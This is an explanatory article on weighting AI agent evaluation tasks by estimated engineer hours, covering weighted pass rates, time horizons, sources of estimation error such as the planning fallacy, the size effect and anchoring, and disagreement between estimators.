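# Software effort estimates and story points as weights for AI evaluation tasks

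## Engineer hours as weights for evaluation tasks

Software effort estimation means predicting how many working hours it will take to build or change a piece of software. Companies use these predictions to set prices and plan staffing, and surveys comparing them with the hours people actually spent go back to the 1980s. More recently, developers of AI evaluations have begun to have AI agents (language models that can edit files, run commands and test their own changes) attempt pieces of real engineering work, and to weight each success by the hours a skilled engineer would have needed. Often nobody has timed an engineer on the task, so the hours are a guess, and an error in the guess can become an error in the agent's score.

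A *work item* is one unit of engineering work, such as a ticket in an issue tracker or a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase). A *task suite* is the set of work items on which evaluators score an agent. *Effort* means the hours a person spends working on an item, not calendar time, since a two-hour fix can wait a week for review.

The simplest score for a suite is the plain pass rate, in which every item counts once. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether coding agents can act like staff engineers (a senior grade in software companies), and each of 19 models makes three attempts at each of 60 tasks. A model's result on a task is the share of its attempts that pass, and its score is the mean of these results. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks that experts estimate would each take a person 40 to 400 hours. Its main score is also the fraction of attempts that succeed, so a 400-hour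 task counts the same as a 40-hour one.

An unweighted success rate measures how often an agent succeeds on an item from the list, but it is misleading when read as the share of the work that the agent can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a developer who uses Claude to write ten pull requests in a day, nine of them minor documentation updates and one a critical infrastructure change. The count of ten gives very little information about the work done that day.

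### The weighted pass rate

The usual remedy is to weight each item by its hours. If *t*ᵢ is the number of hours item *i* takes a person and *p*ᵢ is the agent's success rate on it, the weighted pass rate is

S = Σ *t*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *t*ᵢ

The numerator is the number of human hours in the items the agent completes, on average over repeated attempts, and the denominator is the number of hours in the whole suite. Take a suite of twenty items in three sizes, with hours that are exactly right:

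| Items | Hours each | Agent's success rate | Total hours | Hours in completed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 8 | 4 | 60% | 32 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| 20 | | | 82 | 32.2 |

The agent completes 14 of the 20 items on average, so its plain pass rate is 70%. Its weighted pass rate is 32.2 / 82, so it completes about 39% of the work measured in engineer hours.

The weighted rate equals the plain rate plus the covariance of *t* and *p* across items, divided by the mean of *t*. Here the covariance is −1.26 and the mean of *t* is 4.1 hours, so the weighted rate is 0.70 − 0.31 = 0.39. If an agent did equally well on short and long items, weighting would not change its score. Weighting lowers the score when success falls with length, as it generally does for current agents. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic finds that Claude's success rate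 drops as the time a human would need increases.

In the example, the two 20-hour items carry 49% of the weight, so nearly half the score depends on a few attempts at two tasks. A common rule of thumb for weighted averages gives the effective number of items as (Σ*t*)² / Σ*t*², which is about 7 here instead of 20. For the same reason, an error in the hours of a long item distorts the score far more than an error in the hours of a short one.

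A published case shows how much the choice can matter. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, built a suite of 100 office tasks (documents, spreadsheets, presentations) and recorded how long people took over each: 2.32 hours on average, with a maximum of 8.35. They grade each deliverable on a scale up to 100 instead of pass or fail, but the formula works the same way with a fractional score in place of *p*ᵢ. Their time-weighted score is the numerator alone, so it comes out in hours. Dividing by the suite's roughly 232 hours turns it back into a share:

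| | Plain score | Time-weighted score | Share of total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human submission | 27.79 | 54.45 | 23.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 | 30.13 | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 | 34.73 | 14.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 | 31.29 | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 | 27.14 | 11.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 | 30.81 | 13.3% |

GLM-5.2 leads on the plain score but comes fourth of the five models when tasks are weighted by hours. MiniMax M3 rises from last to third because its score hardly falls on the longer tasks. The margins are small and the suite has only 100 tasks, so these results are weak evidence of which model is better. Still, weighting by hours can change the order of a leaderboard. The undivided figures are also easy to misread, since 54.45 looks like an improvement on 27.79 even though the share is lower. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) sensibly requires evaluators who use such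 scores to state where the weights come from, at what level they apply and how the score normalizes them.

Tasks can also be weighted by price. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark as more than 1,400 real freelance software tasks with about US$1 million in historical payouts, so each task has a price that a client paid. Price is arguably a better measure than hours of what a task is worth, but it is harder to get. Zhou and colleagues had explicit price signals for only about 20% of their office tasks, and three experts estimated prices for the rest. Tickets inside a company usually have no price, which leaves hours as the weight.

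### Hours as an axis

Instead of using human hours as weights, evaluators can plot success against them to see how success declines as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates frontier AI models, does this with 170 tasks that take humans from 1 second to 30 hours. It reports a time horizon, the human task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) takes a coarser approach, giving estimated success rates for research tasks grouped by estimated human time. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

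In the twenty-item example, an evaluator who uses hours as an axis would report 90% success at 1 hour, 60% at 4 hours and 10% at 20 hours, and would place the 50% horizon between 4 and 20 hours. The axis is normally logarithmic, so halving an item's estimate moves its point the same distance to the left whether the item takes 1 hour or 20. When hours are used as weights, recording a 20-hour item as 10 hours removes 10 hours of weight, while recording a 1-hour item as half an hour removes only half an hour.

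### Where the figures come from

Evaluators can get an item's hours in four ways. The oldest is to have someone who knows the work estimate them beforehand, and the software industry still relies on this method. Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* collects surveys of how organizations produce their estimates. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 83% of estimators relied mainly on informal analogy with earlier projects, and at a large telecom company, 84% of project estimates were based on expert judgment. Jørgensen found no study in which most estimates came from formal models. Of the fifteen comparisons he found between experts and models, five favoured the experts, five favoured the models and five showed no difference, though study design seems to have strongly affected the results. Experts did better in every experiment that used a model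 not calibrated to the organization.

Many teams don't record hours. They size tickets in story points, a relative unit that each team defines for itself, so an evaluator who wants hours has to convert them. A newer option is to ask a language model for an estimate. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the duration of software tickets using only their titles and descriptions.

The last source is a timed completion by a person, often called a baseline. It is the only one of the four that involves measurement, but it is expensive, which helps explain why evaluators guess instead. Zhou and colleagues assigned at least two people to each task, added a third when the first two times differed substantially, and averaged the two shortest valid times. For a suite of 100 two-hour tasks, this procedure takes more than 460 hours of paid work. Timing each of the 20 *SWE-Marathon* tasks just once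 would take at least 800 hours, even if every task fell at the bottom of its range.

### Measuring the error in a guess

The basic quantity is the *estimate ratio*, which is the estimated hours divided by the actual hours. A ratio below 1 means the estimate was too low. The estimation literature more often uses overruns, the percentage by which the actual hours exceed the estimate. Magne Jørgensen, in InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, puts the average overrun of software projects at around 30%. A project that overruns by that much has an estimate ratio of 1 / 1.3, or 0.77.

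Ratios of estimated to actual hours are best averaged as logarithms. Suppose three items each take 4 hours and the estimates are 2, 4 and 8 hours. The ratios are 0.5, 1 and 2, which average 1.17 and suggest that the estimates tend to be too high, even though one was half the actual time and another was double. The logarithms of the ratios average zero, which correctly indicates no bias in either direction.

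The mean of the log ratios measures *bias*, the part of the error that runs in one direction. Their standard deviation measures *noise*, the part that scatters around that mean. In the three-item case, the bias is zero and the noise is 0.69, which corresponds to a factor of 2.

A bias that multiplies every estimate by the same factor does not change a weighted pass rate, because the factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. If an estimator halves every figure, the pass rate is unchanged, but a time horizon based on those figures is halved.

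Two correlations are also in common use. A *rank correlation* (usually Spearman's ρ) compares the order of the items by estimated hours with their order by actual hours. A *log-scale correlation* is the Pearson correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and actual hours. Anthropic computed both on 1,000 tickets from open-source projects for which developers had recorded an estimate and then tracked their time. The developers' own estimates reached a rank correlation of 0.50 and a log-scale correlation of 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.44 and 0.46. When the researchers added ten worked examples to the prompt, the model's rank correlation fell to 0.39 and its log-scale correlation rose to 0.48, so the same change can improve one measure and worsen the other.

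Neither correlation is enough to validate a set of weights, because a correlation shows whether longer items tend to get longer estimates, but not whether the estimates are in the right proportion. If an estimator wrote down the square root of every true figure, the order would be perfect and the logarithms would lie on a straight line, so both correlations would equal 1. But a 100-hour item would get only ten times the weight of a 1-hour item, when it should get a hundred times.

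The most common measure in the estimation literature is the *mean magnitude of relative error*, which is the absolute difference between actual and estimated hours, divided by the actual hours and averaged over the items. It is easy to interpret (for example, the estimates are off by 40% on average), but it is poorly suited to evaluating weights for several reasons.

Measuring error as a percentage of actual hours penalizes high guesses more than low ones. For a 4-hour task, a guess of 1 hour has an error of 75% and a guess of 16 hours has an error of 300%, although each is wrong by a factor of 4. The error of a low guess can never exceed 100%. Someone who guessed zero for every task would therefore score better than someone whose guesses were all two and a half times too high. Yet the second person's guesses would give the same weighted pass rate as the actual hours, while the first person's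 would give no pass rate because the weights would sum to zero.

The mean magnitude of relative error also counts every item equally, which weighting is supposed to avoid. If an estimator gets the twenty-item suite right except for halving the two longest items, the mean error is only 5%, but those two items' share of the total hours falls from 49% to 32%. An estimator who halves every item has a mean error of 50%, yet each item's share of the total is still correct. The measure therefore favors the first estimator, even though the second produces better weights.

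### Most likely, median and mean hours

The same item would take different people different times, and the same person might have a good day or lose an afternoon to a broken build, so the single number used so far for "the hours an item takes" is a simplification. The spread of times is lopsided, because nothing takes less than zero hours but an item that normally takes 4 can take 20 if something goes wrong. As a result, the most likely time is lower than the median, and the median is lower than the mean.

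A convenient model for this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It is an assumption, though a reasonable one for times that can stretch much further upward than downward. If the median is *m*, then

- the most likely time is *m* × exp(−σ²)
- the mean time is *m* × exp(σ²/2)

With σ = 0.5, the mean is 1.13 times the median, a difference that hardly matters. With σ = 1.05, the mean is about 1.7 times the median, and the most likely time is only a third of the median. At that σ, an item with a median of 4 hours has a most likely time of 1.3 hours and a mean of 6.9 hours.

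Each task's weight should be its mean hours, because the weighted pass rate is a ratio of totals, which can be found by adding means but not medians. A hundred items like the one above would take a team about 690 hours, but their medians add up to 400.

Estimators usually give a figure lower than the mean. Someone who hears "how long will this take?" tends to picture the work going normally, so the answer is closer to the most likely time. Three-point estimation partly corrects for this by asking for a minimum, a most likely and a maximum figure, usually combined as (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6. For the 4-hour item, using the range that truly holds 90% of outcomes (0.7 to 22.5 hours) gives about 4.75 hours, still well under the mean. People do not give ranges that wide, and if the estimator says 1 to 8 hours, the formula gives 2.4 hours. Jørgensen writes in an InfoQ article that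 minimum–maximum intervals are systematically too narrow, and he recommends setting them from records of past estimation error instead of from judgment.

The mean magnitude of relative error makes the problem worse. If times are lognormal, the single guess that minimizes its expected value is *m* × exp(−σ²), the most likely time. A company that grades its estimators this way rewards them for a figure that, at σ = 1.05, is about a fifth of the mean time, which is what a weight needs.

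Timing the work doesn't remove the difficulty altogether. Each timed completion is one draw from the distribution, and at σ = 1.05 about 70% of draws fall below the mean. Over many items, the few very long runs make up the difference, but only if evaluators keep them. The procedure that Zhou and colleagues used drops the slowest of three valid times whenever the first two people's times differed substantially. This guards against someone who was merely slow, but it also pulls the figure below the mean on the tasks whose times vary most.

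If σ is the same across the suite, medians work as well as means for weighting a score, because every mean is the same multiple of its median and the multiple cancels. If long items are less predictable than short ones, medians give the long items too little weight. For example, an item with a median of 1 hour and σ = 0.5 has a mean of about 1.13 hours, while an item with a median of 20 hours and σ = 1.05 has a mean of about 34.7 hours. The longer item should get roughly 31 times the weight of the shorter one, but medians give it only 20 times the weight.

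## Why effort estimates run low, and how task size matters

If every estimate is 30% too low, the weighted pass rate doesn't change, because a uniform bias cancels out. A shortfall that varies from task to task can distort the pass rate, especially if it varies with task length. Surveys of software projects have found large shortfalls, but a task suite consists of tickets, and errors in ticket estimates follow a different pattern.

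### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term *planning fallacy* in 1979 for the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks overran. For example, a developer may know that the last five database migrations took twice as long as planned and still expect the sixth to finish on schedule. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people forecast by working through the steps of the job instead of asking how long such jobs usually take. Reference-class forecasting grew out of this idea as a correction.

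Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested the planning fallacy in the 1990s on students finishing their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. When the researchers had people think aloud while predicting, most of their thoughts were about plans for the coming task, and very few were about how earlier tasks had gone.

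The students predicted when they would finish their theses, not how many hours the work would take, so their lateness doesn't carry over directly to effort estimates. This difference may partly explain a disagreement in the literature. Psychologists who write about the planning fallacy tend to describe underestimation as close to universal, but *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), which concentrates on working time, reports about as much overestimation as underestimation across the studies it reviews.

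### Overruns without optimism

Jobs can overrun for reasons other than the planning fallacy. A company that wants a contract may quote 600 hours for work it privately expects to take 1,000, which is called strategic underbidding. The client may also ask for more features after the estimate, which may have been right for the original job.

Surveys rarely separate these causes. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen found no survey that extensively analyzed why projects overran, and they suspect that managers blame customers too readily. Evaluators face the same problem with individual tickets. If a team widens a ticket after someone has estimated it, the hours spent on the merged pull request cover more work than the estimate did.

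Overruns can also appear when every estimator is honest and unbiased. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that planners of roads and railways must be misstating costs on purpose, because real costs so often exceed the forecasts. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, showed that selection alone can produce the same pattern. Authorities build the projects whose forecasts look good, and some forecasts look good only because they contain an error in the project's favor. Jørgensen, in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, describes the same effect in software, where proposals with estimates that are too low are more likely to become projects.

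Choosing the lowest bid can cause overruns even when no bidder is optimistic and the estimates vary only a little. Suppose five companies bid on a job, and the logarithms of their estimates are normally distributed around the logarithm of the true figure with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is a factor of about 1.28. The lowest estimate will be on average 1.16 standard deviations below the truth. If the client always takes the lowest bid, the typical project overruns by about 34%.

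Few tickets go through a bidding round, but they do compete for approval. A product manager with a long backlog tends to approve tickets with low estimates, which favors underestimated work. A suite of merged pull requests adds a selection in the other direction, because it leaves out work that engineers gave up on after 30 hours, including some of the worst underestimates.

### What surveys of projects found

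Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed ten surveys from 1984 to 2002 and found that 60% to 80% of projects finished over budget or late. Apart from the Standish Group's, the surveys that measured the size of cost overruns reported 33% or 34%. Including case studies, they consider an average between 30% and 40% most likely. At 40%, the estimate ratio (estimated cost divided by actual cost) would be 0.71. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) repeats that range and reports no substantial improvement over the years.

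The best-known figure is much higher. The Standish Group, a consultancy, reported an average cost overrun of 89% in its 1994 *Chaos Report*, which would mean an estimate ratio of 0.53. Moløkken and Jørgensen asked the company several times how it had chosen its 365 respondents, but it refused to say, calling the details business secrets. The questionnaire also seems to have had no option for projects that came in under budget. Managers of those projects apparently had to tick "less than 20% overrun", which would count savings as overruns and raise the average.

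None of the other surveys drew a random sample. Their response rates ran from 22.5% to 51.4%, and managers were reporting on their own projects, which gave them a reason to understate overruns. The 30–40% range is a reasonable working figure for project overruns, but it is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

### Single tickets

Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, analyze an unusually large public dataset of tickets from Software in Partnership (SiP), a company Cullum ran that built back-office systems for insurers. The dataset holds 10,266 tasks that 22 developers estimated between 2004 and 2014, along with the hours they recorded. SiP's task-tracking software locked each estimate once the client approved the task. In about 86% of cases, a single developer made the estimate and then did the work, and developers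 started and finished half of the tasks on the same day. These tasks are much more like the items in a task suite than the projects in the surveys are.

The typical SiP ticket is not underestimated. Cullum puts the share of underestimates at very roughly 30%. Jones fitted a line through the median recorded hours, and it equaled the estimate at every size.

One reason is that the company's developers learned to pad their estimates by 5% to 20%, depending on the task's complexity. They worked alongside the software's users and had to face angry clients at their own desks when a task overran. Two people who persistently estimated too low worked in client management and sales, where nobody checked their estimates against their recorded hours each week.

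Tasks estimated at one hour took a median of 1 hour but a mean of 1.36 hours, because a minority of them went badly wrong. This mean overrun of 36% is as large as the overrun of whole projects in the surveys. Tasks estimated at two hours overran by more, with a mean of 3.3 hours. Cullum suggests that short interruptions are unpredictable and can take up a large fraction of a short task. Jones adds that nobody spends long enough estimating a one-hour job to notice its pitfalls.

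Long estimates erred in the opposite direction. Tasks with a 100-hour estimate took 63 hours on average. The curve that Jones fitted to the logarithms of all the tasks is

actual hours = 1.1 × (estimated hours)^0.87

An exponent below 1 means that actual hours grow more slowly than estimates. On the fitted curve, the two are equal at about 2 hours, and estimates are too low below that point and too high above it. (One sentence in Jones and Cullum's text reverses this, contradicting their equation and averages.) An evaluator who used SiP's estimates as weights would give a ticket estimated at 100 hours 100 times the weight of one estimated at one hour, but the mean actual times for such tickets were 63 and 1.36 hours, a ratio of about 46.

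The recorded hours also have problems. SiP's developers kept forgetting to switch timers on and off, so they entered their hours at the end of the day instead, and the system alerted anyone who had not accounted for seven hours. In the first five rows of the dataset, four tasks have recorded hours identical to their estimates. Five rows prove little, but a developer who estimates seven hours and spends most of the day on the task has good reason to record seven. If this was common, the real estimation errors were larger than the recorded ones.

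Other habits made the errors larger. Some developers left a task open and logged later, unrelated work against it, so one task with a 14-hour estimate collected 112.64 hours. SiP gave rough estimates for large requests it had not yet analyzed, and clients sometimes approved those estimates unchanged. This may account for some of the surplus in the 100-hour estimates. SiP is also one company in one industry, with a deliberate policy of padding estimates. Results could easily differ for a team whose estimates no outsider sees.

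Jones found no sign that developers' estimates grew more accurate as they made more of them. The ten thousand estimates are also coarse. Six values make up 54% of them, and there are peaks at 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 hours, which are multiples of SiP's seven-hour working day.

### The size effect

SiP's long estimates ran high, but researchers who study time prediction usually describe the reverse. They use the term *size effect* for the tendency to estimate short tasks too high and long tasks too low, relative to each other. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no overall bias in software estimates, because the data contain so many small tasks, which people estimated without bias or even too high. Among projects of at least 100 work hours, the median overrun was about 20%. They point out that more can go seriously wrong in a large project, and that there are more pieces of work for an estimator to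 forget.

A similar pattern appears in tasks far too short for either explanation to apply. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimate that of long ones, both when predicting and when remembering. For memory, this pattern is known as Vierordt's law, after an 1868 publication.

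Optimism about long work as such does not seem to be the cause. *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed or time* (Fradera, 2011) describes experiments in which people predicted how much they would get done in a fixed period, instead of how long a task would take. They expected to be less productive in a long period than in a short one, so they seemed more optimistic about short stretches of work. IT professionals who had 20 hours to spend on a project expected to complete about 20% of it, while others who had 100 hours expected to complete about 50%. These predictions imply total project times of 100 and 200 hours.

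In both formats, people's answers vary less than they should. When the task grows fivefold, the estimated hours grow less than fivefold, and when the available hours grow fivefold, the expected output grows only two and a half times. People seem to pull their answers toward a middle value, whether they are estimating hours or output.

### Regression to the mean

Compression of this kind would be a real bias, but a dataset can show a size effect without it because of how the analyst sorts the items. Items that took unusually long include many on which something went wrong that the estimator could not have foreseen. Items with unusually high estimates include many on which the estimator was too pessimistic. This is *regression to the mean*, in which an item picked for an extreme value on one measure tends to have a less extreme value on the other.

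A small example suite of 27 items shows the effect. Nine items each have a typical length of 2, 4 and 8 hours. Each estimate is half the typical length, the exact length or double. Chance makes the actual time vary in the same way, independently of the estimate, and every combination occurs once. There is no bias and no size effect, and the estimates and the actual hours both add up to 147. The table sorts the same items twice, using geometric means for the averages.

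| Hours | Items in group | Sorted by estimate: average actual hours | Estimate ratio | Sorted by actual hours: average estimate | Estimate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 9 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 6 | 5.7 | 1.41 | 5.7 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 3 | 8.0 | 2.00 | 8.0 | 0.50 |

Sorting the 27 items by estimate makes those with long estimates look overestimated by a factor of two. Sorting the same items by actual hours makes those that took long look underestimated by a factor of two, which is the size effect. Neither result shows a bias.

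The SiP figures show how much of this happens in real tickets. Jones's curve, which gives recorded hours as a function of the estimate, has an exponent of 0.87 and explains a little over 70% of the variance in the logarithms. For a straight line through two sets of logarithms, the exponent in one direction times the exponent in the other equals the share of variance explained, so the exponent for estimates as a function of recorded hours is about 0.70 / 0.87, or 0.8. A task that took ten times as long therefore had an estimate only about 6.4 times as high. SiP overestimated the tasks with long estimates and also underestimated the tasks that took a long time.

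Any real compression that is left should make the logarithms of the estimates spread less widely than those of the recorded hours. From the same figures, the estimates spread about 96% as widely. If the noise is equally large on both sides, the 4% difference is the real size effect, which amounts to a factor of about 1.2 over a hundredfold range of task lengths. This is a rough calculation from rounded coefficients, and the assumption about noise is hard to check. The habit of logging the estimated figure would also hide some compression. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the apparent size effect in these tickets comes from sorting.

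Some survey evidence on projects has the same weakness. In a Dutch survey that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, overruns of more than 10% occurred in 55% of very large projects but only 28% of all projects. "Very large" meant *consuming* more than 200 person-months, so a project planned at 150 person-months that grew to 210 would enter the group because it overran. An American survey classed its 72 projects as small, medium or large by each organization's own standards and found overruns equally likely at every size.

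Some of the size effect still seems likely to be real. In an experiment, the researcher can fix the tasks in advance and average over many people, so one person's bad luck can't decide which tasks count as long. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite experimental results that point the same way as their project data. Estimates for large projects also run low because people forget to include some of the work. Sorting by actual hours probably exaggerates the effect, though, and the real part is probably small for tickets of a few hours.

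Whether an evaluator should sort tickets by estimate or by actual time depends on what they know. Someone weighting untimed tickets has only the estimates, and needs to know how many hours tickets with a given estimate take on average. Sorting by estimate gives that average, and SiP's long estimates would then need shrinking. If the evaluator instead builds a suite of "hard" items by picking tickets that took more than two days, regression to the mean makes the original estimates look too low, even if the team had no bias.

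### Anchors and irrelevant information

Estimates also shift for reasons unrelated to the work. An *anchor* is a number or phrase that pulls a person's later judgment toward it. In *Software Development Estimation Biases*, Jørgensen and Grimstad tested how anchors and irrelevant information affected the estimates of 374 developers at twelve outsourcing companies in Eastern Europe and Asia. They paid the companies their normal hourly rates. The developers averaged a little over three years of experience.

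Each developer worked through three estimation tasks in random order and received one of two versions of each, chosen at random.

- **A number.** The developers had to estimate how many lines of code per hour they had written on their last project. Beforehand, half of them had to say whether it was more or less than 1 line per hour, and the other half whether it was more or less than 200.
- **A label.** The job was a set of additions to a football club's ticket system. One version called it a "minor extension" and the other "new functionality", and the list of requirements was identical.
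- **Irrelevant detail.** The job was an application that takes photos with a web camera. One version added a long passage about the client, a dating company, its matching algorithm and its parties.

| Task | Version | Median estimate | Version | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past productivity | Anchor of 1 | 15 lines per hour | Anchor of 200 | 100 lines per hour |
| Ticket system | "Minor extension" | 85 hours | "New functionality" | 107 hours |
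| Photo application | Requirements only | 66 hours | With irrelevant detail | 90 hours |

All three differences were statistically significant. The first is surprising because it concerns the developers' own recent work. At 15 lines per hour, a 3,000-line job takes 200 hours, and at 100 lines per hour it takes 30. The other two are more typical of what happens in a ticket queue. A two-word label changed the estimate by 26%, and a few paragraphs of background raised it by 36%, both about as large as the average overrun of a software project.

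The effects of the label and the irrelevant background story depended on who was estimating. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure the developers' interdependence, meaning how far people see themselves in terms of their relationships and their group, and split them into two halves by score. In the more interdependent half, the background story raised the median estimate for the photo application from 50 hours to 100, and the label raised the median for the ticket system from 70 to 100. In the less interdependent half, the medians stayed at 80 hours for the photo application and 120 for the ticket system. The numerical anchor worked about equally well on both halves. Jørgensen and Grimstad suggest that more interdependent people look harder for indirect messages in what a client tells them, a habit that is sensible in conversation but unhelpful when the text contains no such message.

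Nobody built any of this software, so the experiment doesn't show which version drew the more accurate estimates. The researchers also didn't adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons, which makes the split by personality less certain than the main results. The main results do fit many earlier experiments, including some in which professionals moved toward a client's expected figure even after being told to disregard it. Absurd anchors also affect estimates. Software professionals who heard that a customer expected a job to take four hours gave a median estimate of 60 hours, compared with 160 hours among those who heard no figure.

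Anchors can also raise estimates, as the background story did, but in commercial work they probably lower them more often, because clients tend to mention the budget they hope for and to call their requests small.

For a task suite, anchoring does more harm when the anchor differs between items. If all the estimators hear that "most of these tickets take about two hours", all their estimates may shift by a similar factor, which does little harm. Labels such as "minor" or "quick fix" appear on only some tickets, so they change those tickets' weights relative to the rest. The order of the list can do the same. Professionals who had just estimated a large task gave a median of 195 hours for a medium-sized one, while those who had just estimated a small task gave a median of 95 hours for the same one. When an engineer estimates a hundred tickets in a row, each ticket can affect the estimate for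 the next. Shuffling the list separately for each estimator at least keeps the effect from falling on the same tickets every time.

### Forecasts of what AI tools save

Engineers now also have to estimate how much AI tools will speed up their work, and those estimates have been wrong. In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 real issues from repositories they knew well. The developers forecast how long each issue would take them with and without AI tools. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on that issue, and the developers reported how long it took. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%.

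Suppose an issue takes 100 minutes without AI. The developers' forecast implies 76 minutes with AI, while the measured effect implies 119, giving an estimate ratio of 0.64. Even after finishing the work, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Evaluators who ask engineers afterward how long a task took, or would have taken, may therefore be wrong to assume that memory is more reliable than prediction.

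The trial used the tools of early 2025, and METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, no longer found a slowdown. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among developers returning from the original trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among newly recruited developers (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

METR considered even these figures unreliable. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI on some of their issues, and many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most on the missing tasks, so METR thought the true speedup was likely larger than its estimate.

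The same reluctance makes it harder to use engineer hours as weights. An estimate of how long a ticket takes "a skilled engineer" has to specify whether the engineer uses AI. As fewer engineers work without it, fewer have the recent experience needed to estimate unaided work.

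## Disagreement between estimators and between engineers

An unbiased estimator will still get individual tickets wrong. One person may give the same ticket different estimates on different days, and two people may disagree after reading the same description. Two engineers will also take different amounts of time to do the same work, so no single figure is correct. Asking more people reduces the scatter in the estimates, but the evaluator still has to decide whose working time the estimates describe.

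### The same person, a month later

*Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (Grimstad and Jørgensen, 2007) describes a study in which seven experienced consultants estimated the effort for 60 changes to an existing Java web application. The tasks came from real change requests, and the consultants estimated them in three half-day sessions about a month apart. They could read the system's documentation but not its source code. Six of the tasks appeared twice, in different sessions, and the researchers assumed that nobody would recognize them after estimating so many others.

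When the same person estimated the same task twice, the higher estimate exceeded the lower by 71% on average, with a median of 50%. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.7. The gap was more than 25% in 28 of the 42 pairs, and every consultant had at least one pair in which one estimate was at least double the other. The specifications contained less irrelevant detail than usual, so the researchers suspect that estimates in ordinary work are even less consistent.

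One consultant estimated a task at 80 hours and later at 30. His first estimates for the six tasks total 112 hours and his second total 72, so this task's share of the total falls from 71% to 42%. An agent that completed the other five tasks and failed this one would have a weighted pass rate of 29% using the first estimates as weights and 58% using the second.

Grimstad and Jørgensen print all 84 estimates, so the scatter can be calculated. The second estimates are only about 4% higher than the first on average, so there was no general drift between sessions. On a log scale, the standard deviation of a single estimate around the person's own typical figure for the task is about 0.42, or a factor of 1.5. When the researchers summed each person's six estimates, the median difference between the two totals was still 36%, partly because one or two large tasks dominated each total.

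The consultants who had estimated more accurately in the past were not clearly more consistent. The researchers had picked the seven from 20 people who had estimated and then built changes to the same system a year earlier, choosing three with high accuracy, three with low accuracy and one in the middle. The correlation between past error and inconsistency was −0.3, but removing one consultant changed it to 0.4, so seven people are too few to show whether the two are related. Consistency alone is also weak evidence of good estimating, since an estimator who answers "10 hours" for every task is perfectly consistent.

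Inconsistency still limits how good a set of weights can be. Hannay's *Better Software Effort Estimation* adapts a model from weather forecasting in which the correlation between estimates and actual hours is roughly the product of three quantities: how predictable the work is from the information available, how well the estimator's understanding matches what drives the effort, and how consistently the estimator applies that understanding. On a log scale, the consultants' first and second estimates correlate at about 0.83, so by a standard result in test theory, their estimates can't correlate with the actual hours at more than the square root of that, about 0.91. The developers in Anthropic's sample of tickets reached 0.67. If they were about as consistent as the consultants, most of their shortfall came from unpredictable work or from misjudging it, and more careful estimating would only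 partly close the gap.

### Different people, the same task

The 84 estimates also differed between the seven consultants. Across the six tasks, the geometric mean of one consultant's estimates was about 13 hours, while another's was less than 4 hours. The variance of the logarithms of the estimates breaks down approximately as follows.

| What varies | Share of variance | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
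| A person's general level, high or low on everything | 33% | factor of 1.5 |
| A person's view of one particular task | 27% | factor of 1.4 |
| The same person's figure from one session to the next | 40% | factor of 1.5 |
| One estimate by one person | 100% | factor of 1.9 |

These shares are rough because they come from only seven people and six tasks, and the researchers chose the consultants partly for their extreme accuracy scores, which may have widened the gaps between them. Still, the split matters for how evaluators assign the estimating. If one engineer estimates the whole suite, any general tendency to estimate high or low affects every ticket equally and cancels out of the weighted pass rate. If five engineers estimate twenty tickets each, their different tendencies add noise between tickets, and the agent gets more credit for solving tickets that happened to go to an engineer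 who estimates high.

An estimator's general level seems to be a stable trait. The Shape of Code's *Employment in the software business*, a post by the Jones who analyzed the SiP tickets, reports that individuals tend to estimate consistently too high or too low, apparently in line with their attitude to risk. Across many datasets of time estimates, he finds about 68% within a factor of two of the actual time and 95% within a factor of four. Those shares are consistent with a noise level of about 0.7 on a log scale, similar to the 0.66 behind the factor of 1.9 in the table. However, Jones's figure measures error against actual hours, while the consultants' figure measures disagreement.

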